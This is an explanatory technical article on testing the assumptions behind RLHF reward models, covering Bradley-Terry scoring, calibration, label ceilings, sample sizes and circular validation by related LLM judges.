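# Testing whether a reward model's assumptions about human preferences hold in deployment

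## What a reward model assumes about human preferences

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to reflect how much people would prefer that response. Developers train it on choices that people made between responses. Developers then use its scores in place of human judgments, because it can score millions of new responses, more than any team of people could read. This method is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of techniques for qualities that can't be checked against a correct answer, such as whether a condolence letter strikes the right tone.

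A reward model's score can replace people's judgments only if their preferences meet certain conditions. Some of these conditions come from the mathematics, and others come from how developers collect people's choices and use the scores. Most are reasonable as first approximations, but each is a claim about people that could be false.

### From human choices to a score

Developers collect preferences by having a language model write two or more responses to each prompt and asking a person, called an annotator, which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2026), describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early assistant model. Annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and each ranking was split into pairs, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's companion course compares a five-point rating scale, with "about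 the same" in the middle, to an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on Claude, which had no middle and so forced annotators to favor one response. With either scale, most developers then discard how strongly the annotator preferred a response and keep only which one won.

Developers usually turn the choices into a scorer by adding a small output layer that produces a single number to an existing language model. They then adjust the model until the responses people chose tend to score above the ones people rejected.

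Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) sort the uses of these scores by stage in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. When a system is answering a user, it can generate n responses and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n sampling. Developers can also use the scores to filter text for further training. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The language model that the scores are used to train, or whose responses they filter, is called the policy.

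### The Bradley-Terry formula

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and which also serves to rank sports teams from match results. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model sets the chance that a person prefers response A to response B at

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

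Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. With a margin of 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%. With a margin of 2, it is 1/(1 + 0.135), or 88%. Scores have no natural zero, so adding 100 to every response's score changes no prediction.

Training consists of choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the model incurs a loss,

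$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

which is small when the chosen response scored well above the other and large when it scored well below.

| Margin in favor of A | Predicted preference for A | Loss if the annotator chose A | Loss if the annotator chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
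| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Suppose 73 out of 100 annotators prefer A to B. The average loss is lowest, about 0.58, when the margin in favor of A is 1. A margin of 3 gives a higher loss (0.86) than no margin (0.69), because the loss is so high for the 27 annotators who chose B. The loss therefore pushes margins towards values that match the actual rates of choice, and penalizes overconfidence.

In practice, almost nobody asks 100 people. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models by users' votes. Users there made more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. A response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison. The training data therefore never contain a 73% rate for any particular pair,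 and the reward model has to infer the rate from similar pairs.

### The assumptions, one by one

Lists of this setup's assumptions differ in how finely they divide them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names four assumptions behind the formula and counts transitivity (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C) as one of them, although it already follows from giving each response a single score. The list below also includes assumptions developers make before and after applying the formula.

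1. The annotator has a preference to report. Someone who must choose between "Hello! How can I help?" and "Hi there, what can I do for you?" may have no view at all, and will click on something anyway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, treat this as the first link in an implicit theory of measurement: people hold preferences, the task captures them, and combining many answers recovers the signal. They think the theory plausible where one response is clearly better, and doubtful for unfamiliar or value-laden questions, on which people may make up a view on the spot.

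2. The choice reveals that preference, apart from random error. A kitchen scale that wobbles gives the right weight on average, but one that always reads 50 grams heavy does not, however often the cook weighs the flour. Slips of the finger are wobble. A habit of rewarding confident prose even when it is wrong, one of the examples in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is the 50 grams. So is a whole shift of tired annotators who lean the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, state the usual assumption as a "stable target preference probability", a fixed rate around which individual labels scatter. They add that public datasets usually omit workload, breaks and what the annotator read beforehand, which makes a shared lean hard to spot later. Words can mislead as well as fatigue: as Ghafouri and colleagues note, "helpful" means informative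 to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

3. One number per response is enough. Take two answers to a question about roasting a chicken, one accurate but curt, the other friendly but missing the oven temperature. A reader weighs two qualities, and the reward model has to put both on one line. Once it has, cycles become impossible to represent. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 70 to 30, and the dataset contains each pair equally often, the best the formula can do is give all three the same score and predict 50% throughout. The classical justification for a single number is a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern from 1947, which derives a utility function from axioms including transitivity and completeness (the ability to compare any two options). Lambert's lecture takes the blunt view that in RLHF essentially none of the axioms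 hold.

4. Only the margin matters. Two superb cover letters with scores of 9 and 8 must split readers 73 to 27, and so must two dreadful ones with scores of 2 and 1, whichever appeared on the left of the screen and whatever else the reader had seen that day. There is a subtler consequence. If 99% of people prefer the version of a letter without a typo, the margin comes out at 4.6. If 60% prefer one answer to another on whether to have an operation, it comes out at 0.4. The margin tracks how predictable the choice is, and the formula then reads it as how much better the response is.

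5. One scoring function serves everybody. A beginner wants every step of a recipe and a professional cook wants three lines. Suppose half the annotators favor the long version by a margin of 3 and half favor the short one by the same amount. The pooled choices split evenly, the fitted margin is zero, and the reward model treats as interchangeable two responses between which nobody is indifferent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets this out formally: each annotator has a utility function of their own, and training fits one function to the average of their choice probabilities.

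6. What the reward model learned holds for new prompts, people and responses. Contract workers comparing answers to homework questions supply the lesson, and a nurse asking about a drug dose receives its results. The mix of prompts, users and responses that the reward model, or the policy trained with it, encounters in use is the deployment distribution. Nothing guarantees that it resembles the training data.

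This last assumption matters because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data people use it on. Some of that shift happens because new users bring new requests. Some is policy-induced shift, which happens when training the policy to score higher makes its responses less like the ones annotators compared.

The logistic curve is a further choice, but it matters little at ordinary margins. Sun and colleagues derive it by supposing that each annotator adds a personal bias to the true worth of each response, and that the difference between two such biases follows a logistic distribution. Assuming a normal distribution instead gives Thurstone's model. If both models are scaled to predict that 73% of people choose the favored response at a given margin, then at twice that margin Bradley-Terry predicts 88% and Thurstone 89%. The models differ noticeably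 only on lopsided pairs. At five times the original margin, Bradley-Terry predicts that about seven people in a thousand choose the less popular response, and Thurstone predicts about one.

### Where the assumptions come in

Two of these assumptions, that one number per response is enough and that only the margin between scores matters, are built into the formula. The assumption that one scoring function fits everyone also appears in the notation, since r takes a prompt and a response but not the person judging. A developer could add that person as a third input, so pooling everyone's judgments is as much a decision about data as a mathematical one. Data collection, including the instructions, the working conditions, and whether there is a tie button, introduces the assumptions that annotators hold preferences and that their clicks reveal them. Using the reward model on new responses assumes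 that it generalizes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) draws a similar distinction by describing standard RLHF as two approximations, one that converts pairwise choices into individual scores and one that extends those scores to responses the policy has yet to write.

Fitting the model does not test these assumptions. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when people's choices do not follow the formula, training still converges to the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real choice rates, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. Showing annotators different pairs can therefore change the fitted scores even if nobody's preferences change. The same paper shows that data can satisfy the formula because of how the pairs were made, independent of human psychology. For example, if a developer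 draws each winner from a "good" generator and each loser, independently, from a "bad" one, a Bradley-Terry model can represent the resulting preferences exactly.

The method can be defended on the grounds that nobody takes the formula literally. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a local approximation to a complex feedback process and denies that it implies human values are scalar. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, since any transformation of the scores that preserves their order picks the same winner. That is correct for best-of-n sampling, but in reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, the size of the margin also matters. In the standard formulation that Raheja and Pochhi give, the ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is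 the weight of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and two responses differ in reward by 1, training multiplies the better-scoring response's probability relative to the other's by about 22,000. Two reward models that agree on every ranking can therefore produce quite different policies.

Fewer people defend the assumption that a single reward function can represent everyone's preferences. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) class this as a problem that improvements within RLHF cannot fully solve, because the usual techniques treat differences between people as noise and favor the majority's preferences.

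### Judges that write instead of scoring

The models described so far are scoring reward models, which read one response at a time and output a number directly. A generative reward model is a language model that writes its evaluation as text, often after some reasoning, and developers extract the verdict from that text. An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to pick the better of two responses. The categories overlap, and many authors use the terms interchangeably.

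How many of these assumptions such a model avoids depends on what it reads and outputs. Some variants in *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, grade a single response from 1 to 10, or answer yes or no to whether it is good, with the probability of "yes" as the score. These variants drop the Bradley-Terry formula but still give each response one number. A judge that reads both responses together and answers A or B need not be transitive or have any underlying score. It can also give verdicts that a margin cannot express. For example, the model in *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) learned from 6,000 examples marked as ties to call two responses equal. However, the judge's verdict may depend on which response comes first, which cannot happen when a model scores each response separately.

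*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used such verdicts to train policies for creative writing. The policy wrote two stories per prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the software dropped pairs whose two verdicts cancelled out. The remaining verdicts were used for direct preference optimization (DPO), an algorithm that makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The judge never produced a score, but the DPO loss still implies a single number for each response, because it has the Bradley-Terry form with the policy's own probabilities in place of the scores. Raheja and Pochhi make this point about DPO in general, noting that it removes the reward model but still converts pairs into individual rewards. Other systems produce individual scores more directly. The judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an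 NVIDIA model, reasons about two responses, then gives each a helpfulness grade from 1 to 5 and the pair a comparison grade from 1 to 6. *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, a later report, describes comparing every pair of responses to a prompt and combining the results into rewards.

Generative reward models and LLM judges keep almost all of the earlier assumptions about people. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) trains a generative reward model on judgments about privacy and uses the mean of the annotators' votes as the target, so it still applies one reward function to everyone. Raychev and colleagues trained their judges on labels from a larger model, which had itself learned from Reddit votes. This assumes that people prefer the story with more votes. With an off-the-shelf LLM judge there may be no annotators at all, and then the developer assumes that the model's judgments of which answer is better match those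 of the people it replaces. Some judges use a rubric, a written list of criteria, which makes the standard easier to inspect, but Liu and colleagues warn that a rubric that omits an important requirement still yields a misleading reward.

Researchers disagree about whether generative reward models generalize better. The *Nemotron 3 Nano* report cites several studies in which they generalize better than Bradley-Terry models, and Liu and colleagues find that they typically do better on some reasoning tasks when both kinds start from the same language model. According to Lambert's textbook, however, they tend to do worse than scoring models on reward-model benchmarks. These comparisons cover different tasks, so both findings may be right. Either way, a model that writes out its reasons still has to judge prompts and responses unlike those it was trained on.

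## Choosing predictions that could prove an assumption wrong

Developers usually judge a reward model by its held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons kept out of training in which it scores the chosen response higher. This is a weak test of the assumptions behind the scores, because it ignores the margin between scores and many different assumptions predict the same winners. Multiplying every score by ten leaves accuracy unchanged, even though a predicted preference of 73% becomes 99.995%. Replacing the logistic curve with Thurstone's normal one also leaves the predicted winners the same.

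Accuracy also depends on which pairs the tester uses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy relative to a particular distribution of response pairs, and warns that benchmark pairs may differ from those a policy produces in training. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were nearly equally accurate on data like their training data. They diverged on other data, and best-of-n sampling picked different responses depending on the reward model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that the scores of ten reward models trained on the same preferences differed by more than a constant shift.

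### Six kinds of prediction

A prediction tests an assumption only if some rival assumption contradicts the prediction. Predicting only which of two responses people will choose more often rules out the fewest rivals. A prediction of how often people will choose each response rules out more, because the reward model can identify the more popular response and still get the rate wrong.

The Bradley-Terry model also constrains preference rates across pairs. If 73% of people prefer A to B, the odds are 2.7 to 1. If 73% also prefer B to C, the model multiplies the odds and predicts that 88% prefer A to C. If only 75% do, no set of scores fits all three rates, even though the preferences are transitive and a model could still predict the majority's choice for every pair. According to Pukdee and colleagues, Bradley-Terry holds exactly when each response can be given a positive strength such that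 the odds for any pair equal the ratio of the two strengths. The odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must therefore multiply to 1.

A model can predict the right probability for every pair of items and still get the probabilities of whole rankings wrong. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which people rank three items in all six possible orders equally often. A model gives one order a probability of a third, its exact reverse a third, and each of the other four a twelfth. It correctly predicts 50% for every pair, but its probability for each of the six orders is wrong.

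A controlled edit changes one feature of a response and tries to hold everything else fixed. A reward model that favors long answers may be rewarding length itself or the better content that tends to come with it, and padding an answer with redundant sentences separates the two. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used edits that increased length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Noisy votes could explain some of this, because if 60% of people prefer a response, a majority of three will still pick the other one 35% of the time. But on jargon and vagueness the models conflicted with the majority more than half the time, which is more than noisy votes alone should produce.

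The edits need checking, because a language model told to change only the sentiment of a review will often fix its typos too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting twice. It turns a positive review negative, turns the result positive again, and compares the two rewrites, which both lack the typos. The unwanted changes cancel on average if they don't depend on the direction of the edit and if their effect on the score adds to that of sentiment. *DynaCF* (2026) uses stricter checks for math and code, where a small edit can make a correct answer wrong, and requires edits in structured domains to preserve every number.

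A reward model can also predict how people would rank whole policies. The tester averages its scores for each policy over the same prompts, then compares the resulting ranking with people's head-to-head choices. Random errors on individual pairs mostly cancel in the averages, but a bias towards long answers does not, so this test can catch a bias that looks minor in individual pairs. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe other ways to evaluate a learned reward, including training a policy on it and measuring the result with the true reward. That works in a simulated game with known scoring, but human preferences have no such known score, so people have to judge the policy's behavior.

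The most demanding prediction is that people will prefer responses optimized against the reward model's score. Suppose one response in 100 has a flaw that people hate, but the reward model scores flawed responses above all others and ranks the rest correctly. Its accuracy on random pairs is 98%, but best-of-n sampling with n = 100 returns a flawed response 63% of the time, because that is how often at least one appears among the 100. *RMGAP* reports best-of-n accuracy separately from pairwise accuracy because scoring just one worse response above the best one is enough to prevent the best from being selected.

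*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found this gap between accuracy and results in training. Reward models with higher accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, tended to produce worse policies, while accuracy on the training prompts predicted policy quality better. The experiments used another reward model to supply the "true" reward, so they don't establish which policies people would have liked.

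A failure after optimization is serious, but it seldom identifies its cause. A tester who wants to know which assumption broke also needs narrower predictions, such as these:

| Assumption | Prediction | Data needed | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators have a preference to report | People mostly repeat their choice when they see a pair again | Repeat judgments some time apart, with the sides swapped | Repeat choices agree little more often than coin flips |
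| Choices reveal that preference, apart from random error | Choice rates stay the same across instructions, workloads and screen positions | Random assignment of annotators to conditions | Rates move with the condition by more than sampling error |
| One number per response is enough | The rates for A over B and B over C give the rate for A over C | Many judgments on every pair among three or more responses | The third rate is far from the predicted one, or cycles exceed what chance explains |
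| Only the margin matters | Pairs with equal margins split people equally, whatever the topic or quality | Pairs of many kinds with similar margins | At a margin of 1, jokes split 85 to 15 and medical answers 60 to 40 |
| One scoring function serves everybody | Predicted rates hold within each group of people | Many judgments per person, with identities kept | Pooled rates fit, but groups miss in opposite directions |
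| What the model learned holds elsewhere | Predicted rates hold for new prompts, people and responses | Fresh human judgments on a sample from deployment | Rates drift from the predictions, or people reject high-scoring responses |

Several of these failures can occur by chance, so their rates need to be compared with a chance baseline. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), panels of five designers ranked four AI-generated images per prompt. Random rankings would make the majority votes form a cycle on 21% of prompts, and the observed rates were 6% to 15% across nine criteria. A few cycles are therefore not evidence against a single score.

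### Testing predicted rates

Calibration is agreement between predicted choice probabilities and the rates at which people make those choices. Across all comparisons where a calibrated reward model predicts 73%, people choose the favored response 73% of the time. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts n comparisons into bins by predicted probability and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{freq}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

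where n_b is the number of comparisons in bin b, conf_b is the average prediction there and freq_b is the actual rate of choice. Say a model predicts 73% on 600 comparisons and 95% on 400, and people choose the favored response 70% and 80% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.078, or 7.8 percentage points. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) reports a reward model with 72.3% accuracy and an ECE of 14.5 points on data like its training data, so respectable accuracy can accompany badly wrong probabilities.

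A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still predict preferences poorly. If the software randomizes which response appears on the left, a model that always gives the left one a 50% chance of being preferred is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell which response people prefer. Errors can also cancel within a bin. A model that predicts 73% on two equally common kinds of prompt looks calibrated if the real rates are 60% and 86%. Checking calibration separately for each kind of prompt reveals these errors.

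The Brier score penalizes both uninformative predictions and wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability that a person chooses A and the outcome, which is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. When a share p of people choose A and the model predicts q, the expected score is

$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term comes from disagreement between people, and no model can remove it. When p is 73%, correctly predicting 73% scores 0.197. Predicting 95% scores about 0.246, barely better than the 0.25 for predicting 50%.

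Most published tests of calibration don't use real choice rates. Thies and colleagues measured ECE for reward models on RewardBench 2 and found that it tracked accuracy closely but imperfectly. Their target was the benchmark's designated best response out of four, which doesn't show how often people would have chosen each response.

Majority votes cause a similar problem. If 73% of individuals prefer A, a majority of five prefers it 87% of the time, so a model calibrated to those majorities needs a margin of 1.9 where individual choices imply 1.0. Dogah (2026) studied this effect in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, using models that classify images and sentence pairs and datasets with about 50 to 100 human labels per item. In all nine configurations, adjusting the models' confidence to fit single "correct" labels gave worse Brier scores against the full spread of human answers than adjusting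 it to fit that spread. The scores were worse by an average of 0.079 for language and 0.003 for images. Preferences between responses probably resemble the language case, since people often have good reasons to disagree.

### The label ceiling

People's disagreement also limits accuracy. Suppose a share p of people choose A over B, and the test label comes from one person picked at random. A model that picks A is right with probability p, and a model that picks B is right with probability 1 − p. The best possible accuracy on that pair is the larger of the two, and the label ceiling is its average over all N pairs:

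$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(p_i,\,1-p_i)$$

If people split 75 to 25 on every pair of responses, the highest accuracy a reward model can expect is 75%. A model with 72% accuracy picks the more popular response on 94% of pairs, because 0.94 × 75% + 0.06 × 25% = 72%. Its accuracy is 22 points above coin-flipping, out of a possible 25. Where people nearly always agree and the highest possible accuracy is 95%, 72% would be poor.

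A model close to the ceiling can still make harmful errors. If people are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the other half, the ceiling is again 75%. A model with 72% accuracy then gets 6% of the unanimous pairs wrong, each time giving the higher score to a response that nobody chose. Zhu and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting accuracy separately for unanimous, lopsided and close votes.

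The ceiling is hard to estimate because the true shares are unknown, and using the observed shares from a few annotators overestimates it. If five people each flip a fair coin, the more common result makes up 69% of the flips on average, although the true ceiling is 50%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) notes that earlier work on annotator disagreement did not address this small-sample bias.

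Zhu and colleagues put the ceiling for their designers at 74.1%, by averaging the observed majorities of five. They describe the figure as one designer's agreement with the majority of the other four, but their formula counts the designer's own vote in that majority. Agreement between pairs of annotators avoids the problem. Two people agree on a pair with probability p² + (1 − p)². If a is the average of this over all pairs, the ceiling must lie between

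$$a \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12 + \sqrt{\tfrac12\left(a-\tfrac12\right)}$$

The ceiling reaches its upper limit when all pairs are equally divisive, and its lower limit when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split. The five designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split four to one on 36.1% and split three to two on 46.6%, so a, the chance that two of them agree on a pair, is 57.6%. If these designers are typical of the profession, the ceiling against one designer's choice is between 58% and 70%, and 74.1% is out of reach.

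With an extra assumption, agreement between annotators gives a single figure for the ceiling. *TripScore* (2025), on travel planning, assumes that annotators are equally likely to err on every item and that their errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers. With three possible answers, 71.7% agreement between annotators then implies a ceiling of 83.9%. The same assumption predicts that three annotators will all agree about 59% of the time. A different rate would have counted against the assumption, but the observed rate was 59.0%.

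The accuracy ceiling must match the type of label. If people split 75 to 25 on every pair, the ceiling is 75% against one person's choice but 84% against the majority vote of three people. An accuracy of 72% is therefore near the ceiling for single-person labels but well below it for majority labels.

### How many comparisons a test needs

Small tests often can't tell a real drop in accuracy from luck. To distinguish accuracies p₁ and p₂ measured on two separate sets of comparisons, each set needs about

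$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no difference (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists (the power). For 75% and 70%, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250 comparisons in each set. Halving the gap to 2.5 points raises this to nearly 4,900.

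Comparing two reward models takes fewer judgments if both score the same pairs. If exactly one of them is right on 15% of comparisons, about 470 comparisons can reveal a five-point difference in accuracy. Estimating the choice rate for a single pair takes many judgments. If 73 of 100 people choose one response, the margin of error is still about nine points either way, so calibration tests pool many pairs.

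These figures assume independent comparisons. If 1,250 judgments cover only 50 prompts, or come from only ten annotators, they provide less information than 1,250 independent ones, because judgments on the same prompt or by the same person tend to be correlated. The tester should use more prompts and annotators, and calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts or annotators.

### What comparisons can never settle

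Some properties of the scores remain unknown however many comparisons people make. The predicted choice between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change any prediction for that prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* states this as a formal proposition. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats it as part of a wider problem, partial identifiability, in which several reward functions fit even unlimited data equally well.

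The unknown constant matters when developers compare scores between prompts. Suppose two answers to a recipe question score 2 and 1, and two answers to a tax question score 102 and 101. A filter that keeps responses scoring above 5 discards both recipe answers and keeps both tax answers, even though nobody can tell from the comparisons which question got better answers. Best-of-n sampling avoids this problem because it compares responses to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues propose asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts, which would link the constants if annotators can make sense of such comparisons.

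Comparisons may also fail to show how much better one response is than another. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free choices reveal less than noisy ones. If everyone always picks the better response, the data only rank the responses. Choice rates do show how far apart the responses are, but only if people's errors follow the assumed curve. Choices alone also can't separate what people want from their systematic mistakes. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) trace this limit to earlier impossibility theorems.

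Whether this ambiguity does harm depends on how the reward model is used. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose finding the decision with the smallest worst-case loss across every reward function that fits the feedback, and using that loss to measure how uninformative the feedback is. The loss is zero for picking the more popular of two recipes whose choice rate is known, but it may be large for setting one quality threshold across recipes and tax advice.

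### Fixing the prediction in advance

After seeing the results, a tester can make almost any assumption appear to hold by changing the bins, dropping a group of annotators that doesn't fit or deciding that only the ranking mattered. Testers can guard against this by writing down the prediction, the data, the exclusions, the sample size and the threshold for failure before they look at the results. Dogah specified three hypotheses in advance, including that the calibration problem would grow with model size. It did on two datasets, but it shrank with size on a third, where the models were barely better than chance. Dogah reported that result as inconclusive.

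The threshold should reflect how large an error would change a decision. With enough data, even a harmless half-point deviation becomes statistically significant, while a test on 100 comparisons can easily miss a five-point drop. For pairs with a margin near 1, one workable rule is to predict that people in deployment will choose the favored response between 68% and 78% of the time. The prediction passes if the 95% confidence interval lies entirely inside that range and fails if it lies entirely outside. Any other result is inconclusive. With 1,250 independent comparisons, the interval extends about 2.5 points either way, which is narrow enough for a clear answer unless the true rate is near either end of the range.

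Testing several assumptions at once requires a stricter significance threshold for each test. Six independent tests at the 5% level have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest correction is to divide 5% by the number of tests. Zhu and colleagues did this when they required a p-value below 0.0028 for each of their 18 tests.

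## Keeping the evidence independent of the reward model

Writing down a prediction in advance is of little use if the evidence used to check it contains the same mistakes as the reward model. If annotators favored errors stated confidently, a reward model that learned to do the same will look accurate when those annotators also label the test pairs. Checking a reward model against evidence that shares its data, assumptions or blind spots is called circular validation.

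Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, measured the effect in document search. They re-ranked the results of systems from a 2024 evaluation campaign using Umbrela, a language model that grades how relevant a document is to a query. Human graders found the re-ranked results better, so it was sensible to use Umbrela inside a search system, but not to grade those same systems with it. Twelve re-ranked systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by Umbrela's labels and between 0.68 and 0.72 by human labels. Umbrela and the human graders disagreed about which of two re-ranked systems was better in 18% of cases, more than twice the rate for the original systems.

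### Agreement can rise as the evidence gets worse

Suppose a reward model and an LLM judge each pick the response that most people like less on 20% of pairs. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree on 68%. If they err on exactly the same pairs, they agree on 100%. A judge that never erred would agree with the reward model on only 80%. A tester who treats agreement as accuracy would therefore rate the reward model highest when using the judge that makes all the same errors and so can't reveal any of them.

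Most real cases lie between these extremes. If φ is the correlation between the two sets of errors, agreement is 0.68 + 0.32φ.

| Judge | Correlation of errors | Agreement with the reward model | Reward-model errors it contradicts | Shared verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs on 20% of pairs, independently | 0 | 68% | 80% | 6% |
| Errs on 20%, partly the same pairs | 0.44 | 82% | 45% | 13% |
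| Errs on the same 20% | 1 | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Never errs | none | 80% | 100% | 0% |

The middle value is realistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.44 between the errors of nine LLM judges on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. To estimate the correlation for a particular reward model and judge, a tester needs a few hundred pairs with labels from a better source, such as people who did not contribute to the training data.

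### Test data from the same source as the training data

Measuring accuracy on ordinary held-out data is the most common form of circular validation. The same annotators label the test pairs and the training pairs, using the same instructions and screen layout, and the responses often come from the same language models. If annotators were told to prefer thorough responses and took that to mean long ones, the test labels will favor length just as the training labels do.

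The tester can check for such a lean by sending the same pairs to annotators from elsewhere, with newly written instructions. If the reward model's accuracy is, for example, 72% against the old labels and 64% against the new ones, the new annotators may just disagree more among themselves, so the tester should also compare the two groups' label ceilings. If both ceilings are about 75%, the drop means that the two groups have different preferences and the reward model learned the first group's.

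If a benchmark's prompts, responses or labels have leaked into the training data, a reward model can score well by having memorized the preferred responses. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) took about 70% of the prompts from unreleased requests that people had typed into a chatbot, and confirmed that none of the prompts appeared in twenty widely used evaluations. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

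That drop could come from leakage, from the greater difficulty of the new benchmark, or from both. On the new benchmark, the model has to pick the best of four responses instead of the better of two. A model that scores the best response above each of the three rejected ones 90% of the time, independently, scores it above all three only 73% of the time, which is a 17-point drop without any leakage. A cleaner check compares the old prompts with ones that people wrote after the training data was final, keeping the format, difficulty and labeling method the same.

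New prompts don't guarantee independent labels. In the factuality part of RewardBench 2, a response is labeled accurate or inaccurate only when two LLMs agree on the label. Kohli chose the older benchmark because judges from the same model families as those LLMs would have had an advantage, since they would have been graded against labels from related models. A reward model trained on those LLMs' labels has the same advantage.

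Sometimes training and evaluation share the same kind of measure. In *RLearner-LLM*, Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026) trained language models to explain answers to exam questions in biology, medicine and law. They chose the training pairs partly by an entailment score, a small model's estimate of the probability that an explanation implies the correct answer. They then used an entailment score as a main measure of success, and it rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and subject. But when GPT-4o-mini compared explanations, 69% of the time it chose those of a wordy model that hadn't yet had preference training over those of a more concise model that had.

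Bao and colleagues blame the judge's preference for length. They may be right, and the same judge preferred another of their trained models to the model it was trained from 95% of the time. Another possibility is that some explanations improved mainly on the measure used in training. Having students compare the explanations without knowing their source could help settle this.

### Judges that are related to the training data

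Developers often use one LLM to write or label training data, then use the same LLM or a closely related one to judge models trained on that data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is named after the resulting inflation of the judge's scores. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. They then compared the students in pairs, using the two LLMs that had written the students' training answers as judges.

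The leakage score is the percentage by which the win rate a student gets from its own teacher exceeds the average of the rates it gets from both teachers. If its own teacher gives it a 60% win rate and the other gives it 40%, the average is 50% and the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%. The published figure is the average of the two students' scores.

For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% when each judge had written the training answers itself, and 19% to 22% when a model that had learned from the judge wrote them. It fell to 8.9% when the answers came from a different model in the judge's series, and to 2.8% when they came from an older series by the same developer. The effect was close to zero when the teachers were GPT-4o and Llama.

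Those students learned by imitating whole answers, whereas reward models usually learn from labels on pairs of answers. In the experiment closest to that setup, the teachers only labeled pairs and the students learned from the labels through DPO. The effect was much smaller, with a score of 5.2%. These students were policies, so the figure for a separate reward model could be different.

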